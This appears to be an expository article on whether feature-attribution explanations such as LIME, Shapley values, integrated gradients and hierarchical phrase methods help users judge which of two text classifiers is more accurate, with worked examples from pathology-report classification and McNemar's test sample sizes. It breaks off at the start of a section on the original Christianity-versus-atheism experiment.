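# Can explanations show users which of two text classifiers is more accurate?

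## What does it take to know which of two classifiers is more accurate?

A text classifier is a program, such as a spam filter, that assigns a document to one of a fixed set of classes. Hospitals and cancer registries run text classifiers on pathology reports, which describe what a pathologist found in a sample of tissue or cells. The classifiers pick out the reports that record a cancer, because reading every report by hand takes a great deal of staff time. Gondara, Simkin and colleagues (2024), in *Classifying Tumor Reportability Status From Unstructured Electronic Pathology Reports Using Language Models*, describe a classifier that does this at the British Columbia Cancer Registry. They built it by adapting two existing language models to 40,000 of the registry's own reports.

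Test accuracy is the share of correct predictions on labelled documents that the developers kept out of training. Accuracy in use is the share of correct predictions on the documents a hospital uses the classifier on. Developers publish test accuracy, which can differ greatly from the accuracy in use that the hospital cares about.

The pathologists and registrars who work with a classifier's output are usually end users, meaning they had no part in building it. They often see an explanation next to each prediction, which shows the words or combinations of words that pushed the classifier toward its answer. A pathologist has some reason to trust a classifier that predicted "cancer" because of the words "invasive carcinoma", but reason to worry if the prediction was based on the name of the clinic. Before asking whether end users can use such explanations to judge correctly which of two classifiers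 is more accurate, it helps to look at how a hospital would decide without them.

### Labelling a sample and counting the disagreements

Take a hospital that has to choose between two classifiers, A and B, each of which sorts pathology reports into "cancer" and "no cancer". Across all the reports the hospital handles, suppose the two perform like this:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 85% | 7% |
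| **A wrong** | 3% | 5% |

A is right on 92% of reports and B on 88%, though nobody at the hospital knows that yet. To find out, the hospital would ordinarily draw a random sample of reports, have a pathologist mark the correct class of each, and run both classifiers on the sample. Reports that both classifiers get right, or both get wrong, don't help show which is more accurate. The comparison depends entirely on the 7% of reports that only A gets right and the 3% that only B gets right.

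McNemar's test uses only those two cells. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, a study of sample sizes in language-processing research, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) call it the standard test for comparing classifiers on the same documents. If $b$ is the number of reports that only A gets right and $c$ the number that only B gets right, the statistic is $(b-c)^2/(b+c)$. When the two classifiers are equally accurate, it exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. With 490 labelled reports, the hospital should expect about 49 on which exactly one classifier is right. If those split 34 to 15 in A's favour, the statistic is $19^2/49$, or about 7.4, and the hospital can pick A with some confidence.

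The figure of 490 comes from a power calculation. Power is the probability that a test detects a difference that really exists, and researchers conventionally ask for 80%, together with a 5% two-sided threshold for false alarms. Connor published a formula for paired samples in 1987, which the statistics company Zarathu provides as R code:

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_d} + 0.84\sqrt{p_d - \delta^2}}{\delta}\right)^2$$

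Here $p_d$ is the share of reports on which exactly one classifier is right (0.10), $\delta$ is the difference in accuracy (0.04), and 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal quantiles for the 5% threshold and 80% power. The formula gives 489 reports. Two other approximations give answers within 22 reports of this, a difference too small to matter to a hospital. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) uses one for language-model leaderboards that gives 483. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* uses an older one, by Miettinen, for perception experiments, and it gives 467. The documentation for SAS, a statistics package, describes Miettinen's method as slightly more accurate in general but prone to underestimating the required sample size.

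The size of the gap matters much more, since halving it roughly quadruples the number of test items that must be labelled. Card and colleagues work through a case with the same 10% disagreement but a gap of only two points. With 500 test items, the power is about 25%, so about three in four such comparisons would miss a real difference. Those that did reach significance would overstate the gap by a factor of 1.9 on average. Getting close to 80% power takes about 2,000 items.

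Using the same reports for both classifiers is what keeps the number as low as 490. Had the hospital tested A on one sample and B on another, it would have needed about 880 reports for each, or 1,760 labels in all. Across 40 pairs of language models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that the paired calculation asks for a median of 2.15 times fewer items than the unpaired one. (Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). That work in fact states that it assumes a paired analysis, so the factor is best read as a measure of what pairing saves.)

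Several popular sample-size calculators return the number of items per group for an unpaired comparison. Kotawala shows that, for close comparisons, shrinking that number by the correlation between the two classifiers gives about half the sample the test needs. In the hospital's case, this shortcut would give about 240 reports, and a test on that many would have roughly a 50% chance of detecting A's advantage.

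Statisticians also disagree about which version of McNemar's test to run. *The paired A–Not A design* favors an exact calculation over the approximate statistic above. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found in simulations that the usual exact version has considerably less power, and that a variant called mid-p needs at most about three extra pairs. A split of 34 to 15 is significant whichever version is used, but the choice can change whether a borderline result is significant. Two models in Kotawala's data differ by 0.46 points on about 10,000 questions, with a p-value of 0.049 on the approximate test and 0.054 on the exact one.

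### Six reports, or sixty

Hospitals do not always have 490 labels, because a pathologist's time is expensive, and published evaluations sometimes use far fewer. *Cancer type, stage and prognosis assessment from pathology reports using LLMs* tested a model on only 60 reports from an outside hospital. The model named the cancer type correctly 89% of the time and the stage 70% of the time. With 60 reports, the margin of error for the stage result is about 12 points in either direction. If the hospital in the running case labelled 60 reports, McNemar's test would detect A's advantage only about 15% of the time.

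An end user who looks over a handful of predictions is in a much worse position. In a sample of six reports, the chance that A and B do not differ in correctness on any of them is $0.9^6$, or about 53%. When that happens, the sample contains no evidence about which classifier is more accurate. A user who correctly marked both classifiers' predictions on all six reports, chose the classifier with more right answers and tossed a coin on ties would pick A about 60% of the time.

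To do much better, that user has to learn from the explanations. This is possible in principle, because the reason behind one prediction may apply to thousands of reports. Suppose both classifiers correctly label a report "cancer", but the display shows that B relied on the name of the oncology clinic in the header. The pathologist now knows something about how B will treat every report from that clinic, including the benign ones. This only works if the display reflects what the classifier computes and the pathologist can tell a bad reason from a good one, and neither is guaranteed.

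### When the test reports differ from the reports in use

A clinic's name is an example of a spurious feature, a word that predicts the class in the training data but not in the documents the classifier is later used on. The labelled test set usually comes from the same source as the training data, so it overstates the accuracy of a classifier that relies on such a feature. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) mention a dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the diagnosis in both the training and the validation data, so labelling more examples from that dataset would not have exposed the problem.

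"Why Should I Trust You?" also describes an experiment that created this situation deliberately. The researchers added ten artificial features to product reviews. Each feature appeared in 10% of one class and 20% of the other in the training and validation data, but equally often in both classes in the final test data. They then trained pairs of classifiers until they found pairs whose validation accuracy agreed to within 0.1% but whose accuracy on the final data differed by at least 5%. McNemar's test on the validation data can't show which classifier in such a pair is more accurate on the final data, however many reports one labels. It can even favor the wrong classifier, as it would have in the paper's experiment with people, where the newsgroup classifier with the higher test accuracy did worse on new documents.

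A test can also mislead because the mix of documents changes. McPhaul, Kreimeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Extraction of Cancer Registry Data from Pathology Reports*, compared two systems on the same 330 pancreatic cancer reports from Johns Hopkins Hospital. One task was to extract the T stage, which describes the extent of the main tumour. Brim Analytics, which runs on a large language model, got 96.4% right, and DeepPhe, which relies on a medical ontology and hand-written rules, got 83.6%. But 72% of the reports were mostly free narrative, and DeepPhe's error rate was 21.4% on those, compared with 3.3% on reports that followed a structured template. Brim's error rates were 4.6% and 1.1%. At a hospital where every report follows a template, the same rates imply a gap of about two percentage points instead of thirteen. Templates became more common at Johns Hopkins after 2019, so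 a test on a hospital's archived reports may show a much larger gap than the systems would have on current ones.

A test can also mislead by scoring the wrong unit, such as single reports when the user needs to classify patients. Toh, Kongkamol and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Application of Deep Learning Models for Case Finding*, trained classifiers to find cancer cases among 675,933 pathology reports from a Thai hospital and tested them on patients from later years. Models trained on carefully labelled individual reports did best at classifying single reports, but they did much worse than models trained on cruder patient-level labels at deciding whether a patient had cancer from all of that patient's reports.

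### What a production-matched test involves

The obvious remedy is to test on the kind of documents the classifier will be used on. Hands, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification*, which compared two versions of OncoID, a classifier that separates reports a cancer registry must record ("reportable") from the rest. Developers had trained the first version on reports from Seattle, where it reached 98.6% accuracy. When the Kentucky Cancer Registry used it, it flagged so many non-reportable reports that staff spent much of their time removing them. The team trained a second version from scratch on about 1.38 million Kentucky reports, then compared the two on about 418,000 other Kentucky reports, sampled to resemble the registry's incoming stream.

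| | Reportable reports missed | Non-reportable reports flagged | F1 | Accuracy (from these rates) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle-trained | 1.0% | 18.3% | 0.860 | 88.1% |
| Kentucky-trained | 0.3% | 9.7% | 0.922 | 93.8% |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged reports that are truly reportable and the share of reportable reports that the classifier flags. A hospital that relied on the Seattle figure would have expected one error in 70 reports but got one in eight. Differences in wording between the two states may not explain the whole drop, since the mix of reports and the labelling practice also differed. Which of these was responsible hardly matters to the registry.

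The Seattle model had marked about half of the 418,000 reports non-reportable, and no human had checked them. On those reports, the Seattle model agrees with the labels almost automatically, and the Kentucky model is marked wrong whenever it disagrees, even if it is right. The gap is far wider on reports with human labels, where the Seattle model wrongly flags 81.9% of non-reportable reports as reportable and the Kentucky model 29.0%. But that subset is biased against the Seattle model. Since November 2023, the Seattle model has screened reports from the unfiltered feeds before staff see them, so the non-reportable reports from those feeds that reach a human are mostly its own false alarms. The fair figure presumably lies between the two results. The Kentucky model does better under both sets of labels, which is decent evidence that it is better for Kentucky.

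The labels used to score the classifiers can also be wrong. Hands and colleagues had two specialists independently reread 600 reports, 300 from each class, and a third settle disagreements. The reviewers changed 62 of the 300 "reportable" labels to "non-reportable", and one of the 300 "non-reportable" labels to "reportable". The staff who assigned the original labels worked fast and preferred keeping a doubtful report to missing a cancer. The Kentucky model had evidently learned the same tendency, since it agreed with the wrong label on 61 of the 62 reports, and the scoring counted each of those as correct. A hospital that wants to measure a four-point gap between A and B should be wary of labels of this quality, especially if one classifier was trained on labels from the same staff.

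Knowing which classifier is more accurate does not always settle which one to use, because accuracy counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as the same mistake. A version of the Kentucky model trained without extra weight on missed cancers had an F1 of 0.971 and, going by its error rates, an accuracy of about 98%. The team rejected it because it missed 2.4% of reportable reports, eight times the share that the chosen version missed. On the test set, it missed roughly 3,700 reports, compared with fewer than 500 for the chosen version. The registry cared more about avoiding those misses than about accuracy, and was willing to read thousands of extra false alarms to do so.

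A hospital can therefore still compare classifiers on a labelled sample when the setting changes, provided it can sample its own reports and pay for good labels. Kentucky could do this because registry staff had been categorising reports for years as part of their jobs. The case for explanations is strongest for a small hospital choosing between two products before it has installed either, because it may have neither the labels nor the staff to produce them.

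### The two-model choice task

Ribeiro and colleagues turned this situation into an experiment, the two-model choice task, in which people see explanations from two classifiers and say which is more accurate. The experimenter knows the right answer from labelled data that participants never see, and guessing is right 50% of the time. In the original version, participants saw the explanations side by side, along with the documents, and were asked which classifier would perform better in the real world. The right answer was the classifier with the higher accuracy on fresh documents, so the task measured how well people judged accuracy in use.

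The hospital's six reports show why a 50% baseline can make explanations look more helpful than they are. Participants who know the subject can judge for themselves whether some of the predictions are right, and with A and B that alone would let them pick the more accurate classifier about 60% of the time. To tell whether the explanations help, an experimenter needs a second group that sees the same documents and predictions but no explanations.

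Researchers also ask people several other questions about explanations, but the answers don't show whether people can tell which of two models is more accurate. Many studies ask participants to rate how clear or convincing they find an explanation, a question with no right answer. A pathologist might give the highest rating to an explanation that highlights "carcinoma" and "malignant" even if the classifier is wrong on a third of reports.

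Other studies ask people to predict a model's output, such as whether classifier B will label a new report "cancer". This question has a right answer, and it tests whether the person understands the classifier. Understanding B may help someone judge how accurate it is, but isn't enough on its own. For example, a pathologist who has worked out that B flags every report from the oncology clinic can predict its output very well, but still needs to know how many of those reports are benign before saying whether A is more accurate.

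In most of the clinical research, people decide a case with a model's help. A doctor sees a patient's data and one model's prediction, sometimes with an explanation, and gives a diagnosis, which the experimenter scores. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a single prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to deploy it. Deciding a case requires the first kind of trust. It also requires trust calibration, which is the match between how far people rely on a system and how often it is right. A doctor could get better at spotting one model's bad predictions without getting better at judging whether the hospital should have bought another model instead.

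## How do explanations show the words and word combinations behind a prediction?

A text classifier turns a document into a number, such as a 0.9 probability that a pathology report records a cancer. A feature attribution divides the credit for that number among the parts of the document, usually by giving each word a score. A positive score means the word raised the number, and a negative score means the word lowered it. A pathologist typically sees the report with words highlighted in one colour for positive scores and another for negative scores.

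A few classifiers can be explained without a special method. Logistic regression adds up one fixed weight for each word in the report, so the weights are the explanation. In a neural network, the effect of "carcinoma" on the prediction depends on the words around it. An explanation has to either reduce that dependence to one score per word or also show word combinations.

### LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in the paper with the two-model choice task. The method works on any classifier because it only requires running the classifier on altered copies of a document.

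Suppose classifier B gives a probability of 0.90 for "cancer" to the four-word report "Oncology clinic: benign nevus" (a nevus is a mole). LIME makes several thousand copies of the report, each with a random selection of words deleted, and runs B on every copy. It gives each copy a weight, which is higher the closer the copy is to the original. Four of the copies might look like this:

| Words left in the copy | B's probability of "cancer" | Weight |
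|---|---|---|
| oncology, clinic, benign, nevus | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| clinic, benign, nevus | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| oncology, clinic, nevus | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| benign, nevus | 0.18 | 0.25 |

LIME then fits a linear model that predicts B's output from which words are present, and uses its coefficients as the scores. On these four copies, "oncology" gets +0.70, "clinic" +0.02 and "benign" −0.02. These scores let a pathologist see that B classified a mole as cancer because of the word "oncology" in the letterhead.

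Formally, the explanation of document $x$ is the linear model $g$ that solves

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g}{\arg\min} \; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $z$ is an altered copy, and $z'$ is a string of ones and zeros that shows which words the copy still contains. The weight is $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the cosine distance between the copy and the original and $\sigma$ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance (0.25 in the table). The term $\Omega(g)$ keeps the explanation short because it is infinite for any model that uses more than $K$ words. Finding the best $K$ words would take too long, so LIME picks words with the lasso, a regression that shrinks most coefficients to zero, and then refits the coefficients of the chosen words by ordinary least squares. In 2016, using 5,000 copies to explain one prediction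 of a 1,000-tree random forest took under three seconds on a laptop.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers simple enough that they knew which words each prediction used, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. This is good evidence that LIME works on simple classifiers, but the method has two weaknesses that matter for pathology reports. First, its standard text version deletes every occurrence of a word at once, so if a report mentions carcinoma in the patient's history and rules it out in the diagnosis, both mentions share one score. Second, LIME explains each prediction with a linear model. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the document. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the altered copies of the document and showing the user the result.

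LIME is still in use. *Interpreto* (2025), a software library for explaining transformers (the networks behind current language models), includes it.

### Choosing which reports to show

Nobody can read explanations for 10,000 reports, so someone has to choose a few. Ribeiro and colleagues automated the choice with a procedure they call submodular pick. It looks for a small set of reports whose explanations together include as many of the classifier's important words as possible.

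The procedure starts by running LIME on all $n$ reports. Let $W_{ij}$ be the size of word $j$'s score in report $i$, ignoring its sign. The overall importance of a word, and the coverage of a set of reports $V$, are

$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} W_{ij}}, \qquad c(V) = \sum_{j} \mathbb{1}\bigl[\exists\, i \in V : W_{ij} > 0\bigr]\; I_j$$

The coverage of a set is the total importance of every word that appears in at least one of its explanations. If "oncology" scores 0.7 in 40 reports, its importance is $\sqrt{28}$, about 5.3, while a word that scores 0.7 in ten reports has an importance of 2.6. Once the set contains one report with "oncology" in its explanation, a second such report adds nothing for that word, so the procedure favours reports whose explanations contain words not yet covered.

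Finding the best set is computationally intractable, so submodular pick adds one report at a time, choosing the one that increases coverage most. For this kind of coverage function, this method guarantees at least $1 - 1/e$, about 63%, of the best achievable coverage. For the two-model choice task, the researchers alternated between the classifiers' explanations as they added reports. In their simulation of the task, submodular pick beat random selection by the widest margin when the simulated user saw only a few documents.

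However, a pathologist should not treat the selected reports as a random sample. Submodular pick chooses reports without checking whether the predictions are right. If B gets four of the six selected reports wrong, its error rate across all reports may not be two thirds. A rare fault and a common one may also each appear only once in the selection.

### Shapley values and integrated gradients

LIME's scores depend on settings such as $\sigma$, for which there is no obviously right value. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed replacing them with Shapley values, which come from a 1953 method for dividing a team's payoff among its members. The Shapley value of word $i$ is

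$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ words in the document and $f(S)$ is the classifier's output when only the words in $S$ are present. The formula amounts to starting with a blank document, putting the words back one at a time in a random order, and noting how much the output moves when word $i$ arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that movement over all possible orders.

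Lundberg and Lee proved that these are the only additive scores with three properties. First, the scores sum to the difference between the classifier's output for the document and its output for the blank document. Second, an absent word gets a score of zero. Third, a word's score doesn't fall if the classifier changes so that the word contributes at least as much as before, whatever other words are present. LIME with its usual weights violates the first property, the third, or both.

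The proof still leaves some choices arbitrary, such as how to represent an absent word. A classifier can react differently to a deleted word, a blank marker and a random substitute. Computing the values exactly is a bigger obstacle. A 200-word report has $2^{200}$ subsets of words, far more than any computer could run the classifier on, so all practical versions estimate the values. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP does this with a weighted regression much like LIME's. It gives the most weight to copies that keep nearly all or nearly none of the words, whereas LIME gives the most weight only to copies close to the original.

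Integrated gradients is cheaper but requires access to the inside of the classifier. Neural networks represent each word as a list of numbers, which makes it possible to move gradually from a blank baseline $x'$ to the real document $x$. The method measures how sensitive the output is to each input along the way and adds up the results:

$$\phi_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

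These scores also sum to the difference between the outputs for the document and the baseline. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced the method, states that it does not address interactions between inputs.

### Two classifiers with the same word scores

*High Dimensional Model Explanations* (Patel, Strobel and Zick, 2020) gives an example of what goes wrong when an explanation leaves out interactions between words. A film review ends by calling the film "not a bad movie", and a classifier correctly labels the review positive. LIME gives strongly negative scores to both "not" and "bad", which suggests that the review would be more positive without them. But deleting either word makes the classifier label the review negative.

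An interaction is the part of a word group's effect that the separate effects of its words do not account for. For a pair, Patel and colleagues take the effect of adding both words and subtract the effect of adding each one alone, which simplifies to

$$I = f(\text{both}) - f(\text{first}) - f(\text{second}) + f(\text{neither})$$

When the text contains other words, the result depends on which of them the classifier receives. The Banzhaf interaction index, which Patel and colleagues recommend, averages the result over every possible selection of those other words.

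Now take the report "no evidence of carcinoma", with "no evidence of" treated as one unit. Suppose two classifiers give it the scores below. A positive score means "cancer", a negative one means "no cancer", and an empty report scores zero. (On the usual logistic scale, +3 corresponds to a 95% probability of cancer and −2 to 12%.)

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| "carcinoma" alone | +3 | +0.75 |
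| "no evidence of" alone | −0.5 | −2.75 |
| Both together | −2 | −2 |
| **Interaction** | **−4.5** | **0** |
| Shapley value of "carcinoma" | +0.75 | +0.75 |
| Shapley value of "no evidence of" | −2.75 | −2.75 |

B is additive, meaning its score for the report is the sum of its scores for the parts. A treats "carcinoma" as strong evidence of cancer but cancels that evidence when "no evidence of" comes before the word. The two classifiers have the same Shapley values because each part's value is its own effect plus half of the interaction. For "carcinoma" in A, that is $3 - 2.25 = 0.75$. A pathologist who saw only the predictions and the Shapley values could not tell the two classifiers apart.

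The difference matters on a report that says "Carcinoma. No evidence of nodal invasion". If "nodal invasion" scores zero in both classifiers and A applies the negation only to the phrase it governs, A adds +3 and −0.5 to get +2.5, which is right. B adds +0.75 and −2.75 as before to get −2, so it misses a cancer. The single-word scores on the earlier report didn't show this difference, but the interaction did. A pathologist who learned that B only adds up fixed scores could have predicted its mistake, because B doesn't connect the negation to the phrase it negates.

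The interaction is weaker evidence that A is right. A classifier that cancels "carcinoma" whenever "no evidence of" appears anywhere in the report would also show an interaction of −4.5, and it would get the report about nodal invasion wrong. To rule out that A does this, the pathologist would need to see A's explanation for a report where the negation applies to something else.

LIME could give A and B different scores, because its weights differ from those that produce Shapley values. If LIME used all four versions of the report, with weight 1 for the full text, 1/2 for each part alone and 1/4 for the empty text, A's scores would be 0 for "carcinoma" and −3.5 for "no evidence of". B's would stay at +0.75 and −2.75. The displays would then differ, but A's could easily mislead users, because "carcinoma" would appear to have no effect on A's output. A measure of fit would help, because the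 linear model reproduces B's outputs exactly but gives −1.5 instead of −2 for A's output on the full report.

The example is also relevant to a claim in *Shapley in Context* (2026), a study of language models on financial text, that Shapley values can be used to compare a feature's importance across models. The consistency property guarantees that if a word contributes more in one classifier than in another in every context, its Shapley value in the first will be at least as high as in the second. The reverse doesn't hold, because two classifiers can give a word equal Shapley values and still use it very differently.

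### Building phrases from words

Contextual decomposition scores a phrase by tracing its contribution through the network. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, designed it for LSTMs, networks that read a text one word at a time and update a memory as they go. At each step, it splits the network's internal state $h$ into two parts:

$$h = \beta + \gamma$$

The part due only to the chosen phrase is $\beta$, and $\gamma$ is everything else, including effects of the phrase that depend on other words. After the last word, the network's final layer converts $\beta$ into a score for the phrase.

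A phrase's contribution is hard to separate from the rest because an LSTM multiplies its internal quantities together. If each of two quantities has a phrase part and a remainder, their product has four terms. Contextual decomposition assigns the product of the two phrase parts to $\beta$ and the other three terms, which all involve a remainder, to $\gamma$. It also divides the output of nonlinear functions such as tanh among their inputs by averaging each input's effect over the orders in which the inputs could be added, as in a Shapley value.

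In a later paper, Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions*, extended the split to other kinds of layer. One common operation, the ReLU, passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The rule for it is

$$\beta_{\text{new}} = \text{ReLU}(\beta), \qquad \gamma_{\text{new}} = \text{ReLU}(\beta + \gamma) - \text{ReLU}(\beta)$$

Suppose "carcinoma" contributes 3 to a unit in the network and the rest of the report contributes −5. The total is −2, so the unit outputs zero. The rule still assigns 3 to "carcinoma" and −3 to the rest. The word therefore keeps its positive score even though the negation has cancelled it, and the cancellation shows up only when the scored phrase includes "no evidence of".

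Murdoch and colleagues illustrate the benefit with the phrase "used to be my favorite" from a Yelp review. Contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. The four other methods they tried, including integrated gradients, scored "favorite" as neutral or negative because they mixed the meaning of the whole phrase into the word's score. However, *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) points out that no such decomposition can compute exactly what a word or phrase contributed, because words interact in non-linear ways.

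A 20-word sentence contains 210 phrases, counting single words, which is too many to display usefully. Singh and colleagues developed agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD) to select a small tree of phrases to display. ACD first scores every word separately and adds the top-scoring ones to the tree. It then tries extending each chosen phrase by one adjacent word and ranks the extensions by how much they change the score. It adds the highest-ranked extensions to the tree and repeats the process until it has covered the whole sentence.

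In the paper's example, a classifier labels "not very good" as negative. Adding "very" to "good" makes its positive score much higher, so those two words combine early in the tree. Adding "not" then makes the phrase negative. A user reading the tree from the bottom up can see that the classifier treated "very" as strengthening "good" and "not" as reversing the result, which three separate word scores would not show.

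Singh and colleagues use "interaction score" for the change in score when a phrase is extended. Unlike the interaction defined above, this change includes the added words' own effect. When "carcinoma" becomes "no evidence of carcinoma", the score changes by −5 in classifier A and by −2.75 in B, although B has no interaction. A large change in score in an ACD tree therefore doesn't prove that the words interact. But the tree also shows the scores of each part and of the whole, so a reader can calculate the interaction by subtracting the parts' scores from the whole's. If the decomposition matched the scores in the example, a tree for A would show +3 and −0.5 merging into −2, and a tree for B would show +0.75 and −2.75 merging into −2.

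ACD can also show where a network combines phrases incorrectly. In one review, the LSTM correctly scored "a great ensemble cast" as positive and a longer phrase, about failing to lift the film "out of the ordinary", as negative. When the two phrases were merged, the combined phrase scored positive, and the prediction was wrong. The researchers concluded that the network had learned a mistaken interaction between the phrases. A later section examines their experiment on whether people can use ACD to pick the more accurate of two networks.

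### Splitting from the top

*Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (Chen, Zheng and Ji, 2020) introduced HEDGE (Hierarchical Explanation via Divisive Generation), which works in the opposite direction. It starts with the whole text and cuts it in two where the two sides interact least. It then finds the weakest point within any of the resulting pieces, cuts there, and repeats until only single words remain. HEDGE measures the interaction between two pieces by taking a weighted average of the four-term formula over different combinations of neighbouring pieces. It scores a piece by running the classifier on that piece alone and measuring how far the predicted class leads the next most likely one.

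HEDGE needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works on networks that contextual decomposition was not designed for. In the paper's example review, "a waste of good performance", LIME singled out "waste" and contextual decomposition singled out "waste of". HEDGE's most important phrase was "waste of good", which shows that the rest of the phrase outweighed "good", the review's only positive word. Oddly, HEDGE's formula splits text where the interaction between the two pieces is lowest, not where it is closest to zero. It therefore treats two pieces that strongly weaken each other's support for the prediction as barely connected, and tends to separate them early.

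Chen and colleagues tested the scores by deleting each method's top-ranked words and measuring how much the probability of the predicted class fell. On short film reviews and BERT, a transformer released in 2018, the average fall was 0.479 for HEDGE, 0.464 for a method that scores each word by the effect of deleting it, and 0.134 for LIME. This comparison used HEDGE's scores for single words, so it did not test the phrases.

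A later comparison also failed to reproduce the result for LIME. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules*, ran similar deletion tests with BERT on the same film-review dataset and on a sentence-comparison task. Averaged over both, the probability fell by 56.2 points for LIME, 54.7 for HEDGE, 52.5 for deleting words in turn and 47.9 for ACD. Rankings like these evidently depend a lot on how researchers set up the methods. ACD may be at a particular disadvantage because contextual decomposition does not extend easily to BERT's attention layers, which let every word directly influence every other.

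Ju and colleagues mainly criticize ACD and HEDGE for being able to group only adjacent words. Words that belong together are often apart in pathology reports. In "negative for dysplasia or carcinoma", "dysplasia or" comes between "negative for" and "carcinoma", so neither method can show how those two interact without including the words in the middle. Ju and colleagues instead merge whichever two groups interact most, wherever they are in the text. Their method scored 62.8 points in their tests and beat an otherwise identical version restricted to adjacent groups.

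### Integrated Hessians

Integrated Hessians measures interactions between words by applying integrated gradients twice. The score integrated gradients gives a word depends on the other words, so the same method can explain that score. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, define the interaction between words $i$ and $j$ as the part of word $i$'s score due to word $j$. The interactions and each word's remaining effect sum to the change in the classifier's output.

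Suppose classifier A's score changes smoothly as its inputs move from absent to present, following the formula $3c - 0.5n - 4.5cn$, with $c$ for "carcinoma" and $n$ for "no evidence of". Integrated gradients gives +0.75 for "carcinoma" and −2.75 for "no evidence of", the same as the Shapley values, so it also fails to distinguish A from B. Integrated Hessians gives an interaction of −1.125 in each direction for A and zero for B. A's interaction is closer to zero than −4.5 because the method attributes more of the joint effect to the individual words. Interaction scores from different methods are therefore not comparable, and a comparison of two classifiers should use the same method for both.

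Janizek and colleagues compared word interactions in two real classifiers on the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, labelled it positive with 98.2% confidence, and a simpler network labelled it negative with 97.6% confidence. In DistilBERT, "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. In the simpler network, most interactions were negative, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". The predictions alone show which classifier is right here, and the interactions help explain why. The interactions are more useful in cases like "no evidence of carcinoma", where both classifiers are right but only one will be right on the next report.

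### Full-length reports and current language models

Most of these examples are a sentence long, but a pathology report may contain hundreds of words. A 300-word report has 44,850 pairs of words and far more groups of three or four. Janizek and colleagues estimated that computing one standard interaction measure for 1,000 inputs with 500 features each would take about 1,000 hours, even with a rough sampling method and a small network. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) reported in *SPEX* that existing methods of that family could handle only about 20 features.

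SPEX can find influential word combinations in texts of about 1,000 words. It relies on the observation that only a few combinations usually have much effect on a language model's output. It masks carefully chosen sets of words, runs the model on each masked version, and works out which combinations matter from the outputs, using techniques developed to correct errors in noisy transmissions. In the review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", single-word methods gave positive scores to "never" and "fails", whereas SPEX identified the pair as a double negative.

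Finding important word combinations can take tens of thousands of model runs for each document. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts this by about a factor of ten. When a large combination matters, smaller combinations within it usually matter too. Decision trees are good at learning this pattern, so ProxySPEX trains a set of trees to imitate the model's outputs on masked text and then reads the important combinations from the trees. It presumably struggles with combinations that have an effect only when complete, because their parts alone would have no effect for the trees to detect.

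Butler and colleagues measured how well each explanation predicted the model's output on new, randomly masked versions of the text. ProxySPEX did roughly 15% to 25% better than the best single-word method, a lasso regression similar to LIME's. The lasso stopped improving after a certain number of model runs, while ProxySPEX kept improving. This suggests that single-word scores can't capture the effects of word combinations, even with more computing. The tests used DistilBERT to classify film reviews and two eight-billion-parameter Llama models to answer questions, so the size of the advantage on today's largest models is uncertain.

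Both methods treat the model as a black box, so a hospital could use them on a classifier it bought without seeing the model's internals. Integrated gradients, Integrated Hessians and contextual decomposition would all need the vendor's cooperation. Kang and colleagues applied SPEX to GPT-4o mini, a model that OpenAI does not release for inspection. By the formula that Butler and colleagues used in their tests, explaining a prediction for a 300-word report takes between about 5,000 and 20,000 runs of the model. That is comparable to the 15,000 copies per explanation that Ribeiro and colleagues used in their simulations with LIME, though their classifiers were much smaller.

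*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) scores pairs of words and pairs of phrases in BERT based on the attention links between them.

Once found, the combinations still have to fit on a screen. ProxySPEX needed about 200 terms to reproduce DistilBERT's behaviour on a single film review, while participants in Ribeiro and colleagues' choice task saw at most six words per document. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets users choose which words belong together and then scores those groups. A pathologist could group phrases such as "no evidence of", as in the example above, and so reduce a report to a few dozen meaningful pieces. Participants in the CafGa study rated explanations built this way as more useful than those from two automatic methods.

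## Can non-experts pick the better text classifier from highlighted words?

In the original experiment on choosing between two models, Ribeiro and colleagues showed participants only highlighted single words, the simplest of these explanations. Both classifiers sorted documents about Christianity from documents about atheism.

### The "Christianity" and "Atheism" classifiers

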